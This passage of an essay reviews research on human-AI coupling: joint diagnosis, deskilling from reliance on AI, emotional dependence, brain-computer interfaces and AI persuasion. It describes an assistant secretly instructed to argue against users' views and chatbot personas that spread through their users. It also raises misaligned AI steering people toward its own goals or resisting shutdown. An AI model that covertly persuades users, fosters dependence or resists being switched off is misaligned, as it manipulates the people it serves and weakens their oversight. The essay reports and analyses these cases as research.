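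Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, less often than people without them. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2 percent, about the same as people without them.

Information got lost in both directions. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but many people did not include it in their answer. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was advised to seek emergency care while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

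These models are several generations old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The comparison with AI alone is also a little artificial, because doctors had written out every relevant symptom for the AI. A sick person at home has to supply that information herself, so she contributes something essential even if she adds nothing to the diagnosis. The kidney trial has the same limitation, since real patients don't arrive with a tidy summary of their case.

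In a few recent studies, people and AI together did outperform either alone. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning* reports a trial in which medical students using a language model diagnosed rheumatic diseases better than the students or the model alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI made different errors that cancelled out. When many separate answers are combined, no single doctor has to know when to overrule the AI.

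*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found a similar gain in inventory management. A standard mathematical method made a recommendation, which went to a person, to a language model, or to the model and then a person. Averaged over three test problems, the model and person together did about 10 percent better than the better of the other two setups. The person made the final decision here too, so letting people overrule a capable AI does not always make the result worse.

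### Work that AI still often fails to do

AI alone is still not good enough for many jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, met that standard in 41.3 percent of projects.

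People could add a good deal to this kind of work. A client can see that a bedroom in a floor plan has no door, and an architect can fix it. Noticing this is much easier than working out which of an AI's diagnoses is wrong. But if the architect has to start the plan again, she has replaced the AI rather than helped it. The index does not test people working with AI, so it does not show how much they would gain from it.

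The room for such help is also shrinking. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded in 2.5 percent of projects. Anyone relying on people's contribution to keep AI cooperative would need to know which of the remaining failures will last, but the index cannot be used to predict this.

### How people slow the work down

Even if a person makes the work better, she may also make it much slower. The thinking that Licklider had to do himself limited how much a computer could speed up his work, and the same holds for any pair. If people must do 5 percent of a job, even an AI that did the rest instantly could not make it more than 20 times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If people must do a share $p$ of the work and the AI does the rest $s$ times faster than before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

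$$S=\frac{1}{p+(1-p)/s}.$$

With $p=0.05$, an AI that works 10 times faster makes the whole job about 7 times faster, and one that works 1,000 times faster makes it 19.6 times faster. A competitor who let the faster AI do everything would finish about 50 times faster than the pair.

Whether the time a human needs matters depends on the job. A patient can usually wait an hour for a doctor to check a diagnosis, but a bank under attack by automated hackers cannot wait that long for each decision. Nickel reports that in 2007 many freestyle chess players wanted longer games, mainly because they thought people would then have a better chance to contribute.

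People can reduce the delay by doing less of the work. If they checked one case in ten, their share would fall from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and the limit would rise from 20 to 200. But they would miss mistakes in the other nine unless they knew which case to check. They could also work faster. An implant that doubled their speed would raise the limit from 20 to 40, but only if they spent their time communicating rather than thinking.

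Slow human work holds up an AI only when the AI has to wait for it. A person who collects soil samples for next year's research does not delay this year's. Salib and Goldstein's trade between people and AI could therefore still work despite a large difference in speed, if people did tasks the AI could hand over and come back to later. Under Buterin's plan, people would take part in each decision, so the AI would have to wait every time.

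### What accuracy does not measure

All these comparisons measure accuracy, but people also contribute their own preferences. For example, an AI may be better than an eighty-year-old woman at predicting how well her hip replacement would go. But it cannot look up whether a few more years of gardening are worth the risk to her, because that depends on what she wants. If she decides against the operation, she has not made a mistake that a more accurate system would have prevented.

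A patient's consent is different from information about her wishes. Even if an AI could predict with 99 percent accuracy that she would agree to an operation, a surgeon who went ahead without asking her would wrong her. Vaccaro and colleagues recognise that when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or when an AI does not share human values, it can make sense to measure only whether AI helps people. In such cases, a human-AI pair that is slightly less accurate than the AI alone may still be the better choice.

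People can also take responsibility for a decision, but only if they have some control over it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that organisations use the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safe without explaining what the human does. Someone who has ten seconds to review a loan refusal, and cannot see the reasons for it, adds neither accuracy nor real oversight. She may even make the applicant worse off. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under European data protection law apply only to "solely" automated decisions, so a company could avoid them by adding a person who has no effect. They want researchers to study what such people can see, when they can step in and whether stepping in changes anything. Oversight that gave people enough information and time to change a decision would slow the work down.

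Aims, consent and accountability are good reasons for people to insist on a part in decisions, but they give a misaligned AI no reason to include people. An AI that needed a doctor to catch its mistakes would have a motive to keep her, whatever its goals, as long as she caught more mistakes than she caused. It would have no such motive to ask for her consent unless it already cared about consent. Musk's suggestion that AI might need people as a "source of will" doesn't solve this problem, because an AI that might fight people already has goals of its own.

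## Whether relying on AI weakens skill and judgement

A person who works with a strong AI improves its accuracy mainly by noticing its mistakes. Most specialists learned to do this before they had AI to help them. If relying on AI weakens that ability, or stops younger people from acquiring it, human-AI pairs will get worse at correcting their own mistakes. People will also find it harder to stop working with the AI, and the AI will have less reason to keep working with them.

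### How reliance becomes dependence

Psychologists call it "cognitive offloading" when people use something outside the head, such as a shopping list, to make mental work easier. Much of it is harmless. Someone who always splits restaurant bills with a calculator may get slower at division, but she still knows what to divide by what, and she will notice if a mistake leaves four friends owing £900 each.

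A translator who lets AI write her drafts and only corrects them could get out of practice at translating. Checking a translation takes much the same knowledge as writing one, so she would gradually miss more of the AI's mistakes. Meanwhile, her clients would get used to faster delivery, and soon she could not afford to go back to working alone.

Suppose an AI translates 90 sentences in 100 correctly and a human translator fixes five of its ten mistakes, so that together they get 95 right. Alone, she would get 85. Five years later she fixes only one of the ten mistakes, and alone she would get 60 right. Together they still get 91 right, a drop her clients may not notice, but giving up the AI would now mean 31 fewer correct sentences in every 100, up from 10.

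*Cognitive Debt* (2026), which models this process mathematically, defines the debt as work that people produced with AI but could not reproduce, verify or correct without it. They can reduce it through practice, such as working out a result by hand. Using AI as a tutor that makes them reason for themselves adds nothing to the debt. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports a survey of 299 science and engineering students and proposes a cycle in which delegating work to AI makes students less able to do it alone, so they delegate more.

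### Experts who already had the skill

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. In late 2021 four Polish clinics began using an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, though only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards.

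With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. This was higher than the 22.4 percent they found with it off, but no better than their rate before they had the AI. Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials comparing doctors with and without AI over the same period may therefore exaggerate how much it helps.

The study cannot show that AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Detection rates also fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest, as would happen if those high rates had been partly luck. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's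 *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 31.9 percent of examinations before using AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first phase to the last. The experienced doctors' rate stayed at 27 to 28 percent throughout.

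Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the second suggests why their results differed. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around each growth may look less carefully when the boxes are missing, then recover once she expects to work without them. That would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill. But the Norwegian trial might also have missed a real loss of skill. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and all seven were still learning, so their improvement could have hidden some decline.

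### People who are still learning

An expert who gets out of practice can probably recover, but a beginner who leaves the work to AI may never learn the skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on learning with AI in maths classes at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 percent worse on a later test that they took alone. Students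 with the tutor solved 127 percent more practice problems and did as well on the test as those without AI.

Losses also appear over longer periods. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months, comparing those who started using AI with those who had not yet. After starting, students' homework scores rose by 18 percent and they spent 30 percent less time on homework, but within six months their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 percent. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18 and 24 percent, and the full drop took about two years to appear. Students chose when to start using AI, and some may have started because they were already losing interest in school, but the pattern fits the experiments. *PAUSE* (2026) reports a similar result from ten years of data on an online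 tutor. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems AI could answer and did worse on later supervised tests.

AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use any AI they liked. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays without help.

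The two results are compatible because the American students had a fixed session and little to gain by finishing early, while the Chinese students could use AI to finish their homework sooner. The American students with AI studied for as long as those without it, but spent more of the time reading and less writing. Strömberg and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated among the roughly 80 percent of AI users who got high homework marks in an exceptionally short time, which suggests that AI was doing the homework. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students lost little. Whether AI weakens learners' skills seems to depend largely on whether they still do the thinking.

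AI may also make people less willing to try. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, participants worked on fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 71 percent of these, and the group that had worked without it solved 77 percent. In a similar experiment on reading, the figures were 76 and 89 percent, and the AI group skipped 8 percent of the questions, against 1 percent for the others.

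Ten minutes is too short for people to forget how to add fractions, so fading skill does not explain this result. The AI group had less practice, and Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why they might also have given up sooner: doing a task by hand feels slow after an AI has finished it in seconds, and people who never struggle with a problem do not find out that they can solve it. The experiments lasted about a quarter of an hour and paid nothing for correct answers, so they do not show whether people would give up as easily at work or whether the effect lasts until the next day.

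### Learning to catch the machine's mistakes

None of these experiments directly tested whether people could still supervise an AI, but Shen and Tamkin (2026) came closer in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Then, without AI, everyone took a quiz on how Trio works, what one piece of code does and why another fails.

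The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people would need to check an AI's code. During the tasks, people without AI typically ran into three errors and had to work out what had gone wrong, while those with AI typically ran into one.

Results within the AI group varied widely. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

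| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

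The groups in Shen and Tamkin's study are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may just have asked better questions. The study measured an hour of learning, while programmers build their skills over years. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke questioned whether the study proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers concluded. The study does suggest that people can finish a job with AI and still be unable to tell when the result is broken. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to have a larger effect because they need even less from the user.

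People who already know the subject may fare better. Contractor and Reyes mention a study of patent lawyers in which senior lawyers wrote better on their own after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior lawyers did not. If that holds more widely, today's experts could become better supervisors of AI while fewer people learn enough to replace them.

### Brain activity while writing with ChatGPT

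The most famous study of AI and thinking provides some of the weakest evidence. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) used electrodes on the scalp to record the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one used nothing. Connectivity, meaning how closely the signals at different electrodes were related, was lowest in the ChatGPT group. Its members also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting them. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions, and those who had to write without ChatGPT after using it still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands.

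In a comment on the study by Kosmyna and colleagues, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that the study needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without clearly explaining how they allowed for chance findings. In one frequency band, a count of significant connections suggested that people using ChatGPT were more engaged than people using no tools. The search engine group could quote their essays just as well as the group without tools, which does not fit the idea that any outside help weakens memory.

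Even if the measurements are right, they mostly show that people think less about work they have handed over. That is the purpose of handing it over, so it does not mean they have become less able to think. Only the fourth session could show a lasting effect, and it involved few people writing about topics they had already seen. The school experiments are much better evidence that reliance can do harm, because they tested what students could do afterwards.

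### Emotional dependence

People can also find it hard to stop using an AI because they are attached to it. In the best-known controlled study, from 2025, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and randomly varied whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. At the end, people who had used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. However, participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may chat more.

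Users' attachment became obvious in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Some users said they had lost a friend, and after many complaints the company gave paying customers access to the old model again within days. Such attachment adds to the usual worry that an AI will resist being switched off, which is part of the conflict that coupling is meant to prevent. If enough people loved an AI, it could be hard to switch off even if it had no inclination to resist.

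*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 LessWrong post by Adele Lopez, describes a stranger form of attachment, in which some users came to believe that a conscious persona had awakened in their chatbot. They published its writings online, including prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots, and some campaigned for AI rights. Lopez compares the personas to parasites because they appear to spread through their users while the users' lives suffer. Like viruses, they can spread without intending to, because personas that prompt people to post about them will turn up in more places.

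If Lopez is right, these pairs are a harmful symbiosis. In Rainey's imagined future, an AI that children inherit does well only if the family does, but a persona that spreads through forum posts can keep spreading even if its user loses a job or a marriage. Lopez's evidence is mainly public posts, so it does not show how common such pairs are. Some users may have been playing a role, and others may already have been unwell.

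### Whether AI differs from earlier tools

People who defend reliance on AI often argue that every tool since writing has made people lose some skill. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. The king was probably right that people who write things down memorise less, but few of us would give up books for an ancient poet's memory. Shen and Tamkin give the more recent example of accountants, who moved on to looking for better tax strategies when software took over their calculations.

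This is a good reply when people do move on to something more valuable. Contractor and Reyes' students did so on a small scale, writing less but reading and learning more. But an AI that can do the calculations can increasingly devise the tax strategy too, so the accountant may hand that over as well. If she supervises the AI instead, she needs the skills she has stopped practising. Even a calculator is harmless mainly to people who have already learned arithmetic. Liu and colleagues point out that children who never master fractions will struggle with algebra.

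Earlier tools also had no goals. If AI were reliable, well aligned and always available, losing a skill to it might matter no more than being unable to light a fire without matches. But proposals for joining people and machines have to work even when AI falls short of this. A misaligned AI might make mistakes that serve its own goals, and an accountant who can no longer check a tax return would not notice them.

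Loss of skill undermines several routes to peace. Someone who is capable only while an AI is helping her has not reached parity with that AI. Fading skills also make the dependence between people and AI more one-sided. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation became harder to sustain as the AI got better at managing alone. If people's skills fade as well, ending the partnership hurts them more and the AI less.

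### Designs that preserve skill

The best-tested remedy is the tutor in the Turkish school, which used hints written by teachers. It prevented nearly all the harm that the ordinary chatbot did, but students learned no more with it than they did alone.

In Liu and colleagues' largest experiment, people who had asked an ordinary chatbot for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems alone, while those who had asked it for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had scored similarly on an earlier test, so ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but the people who asked for hints may have cared more about learning.

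Students whose AI tutor withholds answers can still get them from other chatbots. The Chinese students could have used AI to explain their homework, but most apparently used it to do the homework. Liu and colleagues consider tutoring modes and limits on use to be "band-aids" for this reason. They would prefer developers to build AI systems designed to improve what people can do unaided, though none of their experiments tested such a system.

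Regular practice without AI may not be enough to keep experts alert. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days, and their detection rate still fell, though AI may not have been the cause. The Norwegian doctors worked without AI for months at a time and showed no clear loss, but the trial did not compare different schedules.

Employers and schools could test people without AI to find out whether they are losing skill. Results with AI are a poor guide to how well people do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, researchers tried to predict people's performance alone from their performance when AI was available. The predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for those who had not. A hospital that looked only at how its doctors performed with AI could similarly overestimate how well they would perform if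 the system failed.

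## Whether a coupled person still acts for themselves

Someone can keep all her skills and still lose control of her life if a machine decides how she uses them. Agency is a person's capacity to form her own aims and act on them. A BCI could misread her and do something she never intended, or an AI could influence her and change her intentions. The identity route aims to keep people safe by making them part of a larger agent. Either failure would be a serious problem for it, because a larger agent that no longer acts on a person's aims has not protected her.

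### When the machine finishes the movement

Brain signals are noisy, so people who steer a robotic arm by thought often miss. Engineers therefore use shared control, in which software infers what the person is trying to do and helps complete the movement. Speech implants work similarly when a language model picks the most likely word.

In 2025 a team led by the engineer Jonathan Kao tested two AI "copilots" of this kind. According to UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), three of the four participants had no motor impairment and the fourth was a man paralysed from the waist down. They used EEG caps rather than implants, and the AI followed the task through a camera. They first moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for at least half a second, and then used a robotic arm to move four blocks to new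 positions on a table.

All four were significantly faster with the AI. According to the study's abstract, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the paralysed man hit targets with the cursor at 3.9 times his rate without it. He moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot, but could not complete the task without it.

The copilot could take little control away from him, since he had so little to begin with. In Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), one of the researchers compares the system with the constant help that many paralysed people now need from caregivers. A man who fetches his own drink with a partly automatic arm is more independent than one who has to ask someone else for it.

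But the researchers chose the targets, so the experiment could not show what happens when someone wants something unexpected. An expert reaction published by the Science Media Centre points out that once a goal is known, the movements that follow are often predictable. Identifying the goal is harder. A copilot can infer it from context and past behaviour, which works well until the person departs from her habits.

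Suppose a woman drinks coffee on nine mornings out of ten and water on the tenth. Today she wants water, and the arm's software picks up a brain signal that is three times as likely if she wants water as if she wants coffee. If the software combines the signal with her habits, the probability that she wants water is

$$P(\text{water}\mid\text{signal})=\frac{0.1\times3}{0.1\times3+0.9\times1}=0.25,$$

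so the arm reaches for the coffee. With a clearer signal that favoured water by 20 to 1, the probability would be about 0.69 and she would get her water. The software can be right on most mornings and still overrule her on the mornings when she changes her mind.

More help from the software can leave the user with less control. When the software gives more weight to its own prediction, it corrects more of her errors, but she has to signal an unusual wish more clearly. It could ask her to confirm each choice, but that would take time. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which users preferred to have more control, even though highly autonomous systems could outperform direct control by the user.

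### Feeling in control without being in control

The sense of agency is the feeling of being the one who acts. This feeling is usually accurate, but it can be wrong when a person acts through a BCI. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, had people control movements on a screen through a BCI and sometimes altered what they saw. People generally felt less in control when the movement differed from what the decoder had read. But when the alteration corrected a movement that was going badly, a larger alteration could make them feel more in control.

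People seem to judge whether they acted partly by whether the result is what they wanted. Someone moving her own arm can also feel where it is, but a BCI user often gets feedback only from a screen. In 2022 Serino and colleagues tested a man with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) whose implant moved his hand by stimulating his arm muscles. His sense of agency also depended on whether the feedback matched the command the decoder had read, and the researchers found signs of this in his motor cortex. With one participant, the study is only a first indication of how people with implants experience their actions.

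These findings make one of Musk's predictions more plausible but less reassuring. He expects a person whose AI layer solved a problem to think "I got it". She might well think so if the answer came quickly and was the one she had hoped for. She might also think so if the AI had done all the work, or had steered her towards an answer that suited its own goals. She and the AI may therefore still be two agents, even if they feel like one to her.

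### What people with implants report

Some people come to regard a device as part of themselves. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen people given an experimental epilepsy implant in an Australian trial. Electrodes on the brain's surface recorded its activity, software learned each patient's patterns, and a handheld device warned of a likely seizure. The patient could then take medication or find somewhere safe.

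Four of the six patients felt more confident or more in control. One man could do things he had avoided, such as playing cricket. Another patient ignored the warnings and carried on as before. But Patient 3 found the device was "always beeping and always red". She had coped with epilepsy by not thinking of herself as an epileptic, and the warnings made this impossible. She felt she had no control over what she was going to do, and became depressed.

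Patient 6 had the opposite experience. The device seemed alien at first, but she gradually got used to it, and by the end she said "it became me". She slept better, worried less and could bake and take a bath safely. She also felt that nothing could stop her, which Gilbert and colleagues think may be a sign that her view of her abilities was distorted. They could not independently check the accuracy of any of the patients' accounts, and six interviews are too few to show how common each reaction is.

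Patient 6 appears to be Rita Leggett, whose story later became well known. According to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*, doctors diagnosed her with severe epilepsy when she was three, and as an adult she barely left the house. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a 2021 article in *The New Yorker*, describes how a warning once gave her time to get home from the hairdresser and safely into bed. She said of the device, "We became one."

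In 2013 NeuroVista, the company that made the implant, ran out of money. Nobody would be able to help if the battery failed or the site became infected, so the implant had to come out. Leggett kept it for as long as she could. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews with one patient from the trial over six years. She reported being more able to act, and more continuous as a person, while she had the device. Its removal left her with lasting trauma. The researchers argue that removing the device robbed her of new capacities for agency and may have violated her rights.

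Whether she lost part of her mind depends on whether minds can extend into devices, which is the question in dispute over Otto's notebook. *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* (Cassinadri and Ienca, 2024) analyses her case under both kinds of theory. Even if minds cannot extend into devices, the surgeons removed a tool that she relied on and loved, which could still be a serious harm.

Leggett's case is probably the best evidence that a person can feel at one with a machine. It also shows that the machine doesn't have to do much. Her implant gave her a warning and left her to decide how to respond, which may be why she felt so free. It did not move her body, stimulate her brain or make decisions. Like Otto's notebook, it also had no goals that could conflict with hers.

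### When a device changes what someone wants

Deep brain stimulation (DBS), which doctors use for Parkinson's disease and sometimes for psychiatric conditions, can affect a person's aims more directly. A battery-powered device sends regular electrical pulses to electrodes deep in the brain.

Brain stimulation can change mood abruptly. Gilbert, in *The psychological impacts of implantable brain-computer interfaces on human agency and autonomy*, describes a case doctors reported in 1999, in which a woman with Parkinson's disease began to cry during stimulation and said she no longer wished to live. Her despair lifted within about ninety seconds after the doctors stopped the current.

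Other changes are subtler. In 2014 Mantione and colleagues described a man who received deep brain stimulation (DBS) for obsessive-compulsive disorder and developed a passion for the singer Johnny Cash. When the battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. The new taste did him no harm, and he presumably experienced it as his own. Observers could see that it depended on the stimulation, but he may not have been able to tell from how it felt.

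In a much more serious Dutch case from 2004, stimulation relieved a man's severe Parkinson's symptoms but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. Without it he was calm and could think clearly but was bedridden. While the stimulator was off, his doctors asked him to choose. He chose to have it on, although this meant living in a psychiatric hospital.

Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. Farsight, a magazine about the future, reports that case studies of Parkinson's patients show a significant number of psychiatric changes after DBS surgery. Frederic Gilbert studied 17 DBS patients and found that those who had felt more alienated by their illness before surgery felt more estranged from themselves afterwards. But in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018), Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found many claims that DBS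 alters personality, identity or autonomy but very little primary research to support them, as ethicists had mostly cited a few striking cases and one another's work.

The cause of a change is also hard to identify. Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can both alter mood and motivation, and doctors often reduce the drugs after the operation. A patient may also be adjusting to suddenly being well. The cases show that stimulation can change what a person wants, but not how often it does so.

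Healthy people would have less reason to take this risk. In *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025) warn that the long-term mental effects of repeated non-medical stimulation are largely unknown. They also observe that people have much less control over signals that bypass the senses, a concern niplav also raised about letting an AI write to the brain. They want companies to test implants for subtle effects on thought and feeling before selling them.

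### Handing decisions to a chatbot

An AI can influence a person's aims without access to their brain. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs about their situation, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their values. Losing a skill does not count unless it leads to one of these.

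The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used Claude to rate each conversation from "none" to "severe". In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion, or a user might leave one decision after another to Claude. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort a user's beliefs, at 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

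In a study of conversations with Claude, some users asked it what to say to a partner, sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message. A few regretted this immediately and said things like "it wasn't me". The study found signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018 percent of conversations and had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent. Both figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret.

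These percentages are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 percent would be 76,000 conversations each day. The figures are rough. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, and their main check on Claude's ratings was that more than 95 percent fell within one level of a human's rating, a generous standard on a four-level scale. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the results may not apply to other companies' chatbots.

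Users mostly sought this influence themselves. They asked whether they were wrong, whether someone loved them and what they should do, and they seldom objected to the answers. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. A company that trained its AI on such ratings could reward it for taking over people's decisions. But when Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores answers during training, its scores neither strongly favoured nor strongly penalised this behaviour.

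People can ask for advice and still act for themselves, as they do when they sensibly defer to doctors and friends. They lose agency when they would not stand by the result. A message that someone sends and then disowns is a clear case, even without an implant.

### How well AI can change people's minds

AI can also be very persuasive when someone instructs it to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

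The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved it by another 4.6. After the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, it still beat them by about four points. In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI by 21.3 pence.

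The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion depended on how many factual claims a speaker made, whether or not they were accurate, and participants largely couldn't tell which were false. Musk's plan to speed up communication between people and AI might therefore help the AI change a person's mind more than it helps her check what the AI tells her.

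Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants talked to the AI because researchers paid them to, and ordinary users may not spend 14 minutes on an argument about policy.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday life. They built an AI assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used a normal assistant, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the same topic.

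The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a ballot on the policy, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert version mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. Rarity doesn't fully explain the difference, because people whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the arguments heard more of them but were no more persuaded. A passing remark probably persuades people much less than a sustained discussion does.

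Users were also slightly more likely than others to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to go on using it. But noticing bias may not be enough to protect someone. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* reports on an experiment in which people who recognised a chatbot's political bias were swayed just as much as those who did not. Quitting the assistant would protect them, but that is harder for someone who relies on it for most of what she does.

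The experiment by Velez and colleagues is good evidence that a company cannot easily change people's politics by slipping arguments into unrelated conversations. It is weaker evidence about subjects that users bring up themselves. Few people ask a chatbot about basic income, but many ask about their relationships, where Sharma and colleagues found the most potential for disempowerment. The more closely a person is coupled to an AI, the more of her life she discusses with it, and the less it needs to introduce a subject by stealth.

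### Whether the original person survives

Some philosophers worry that a person who merges with AI could cease to exist. In *Artificial You* (2019), Susan Schneider criticizes the view, common among people who want to merge, that a person is a pattern of information, like a program that can run on different machines. If that view is right, replacing parts of the brain with chips might seem safe.

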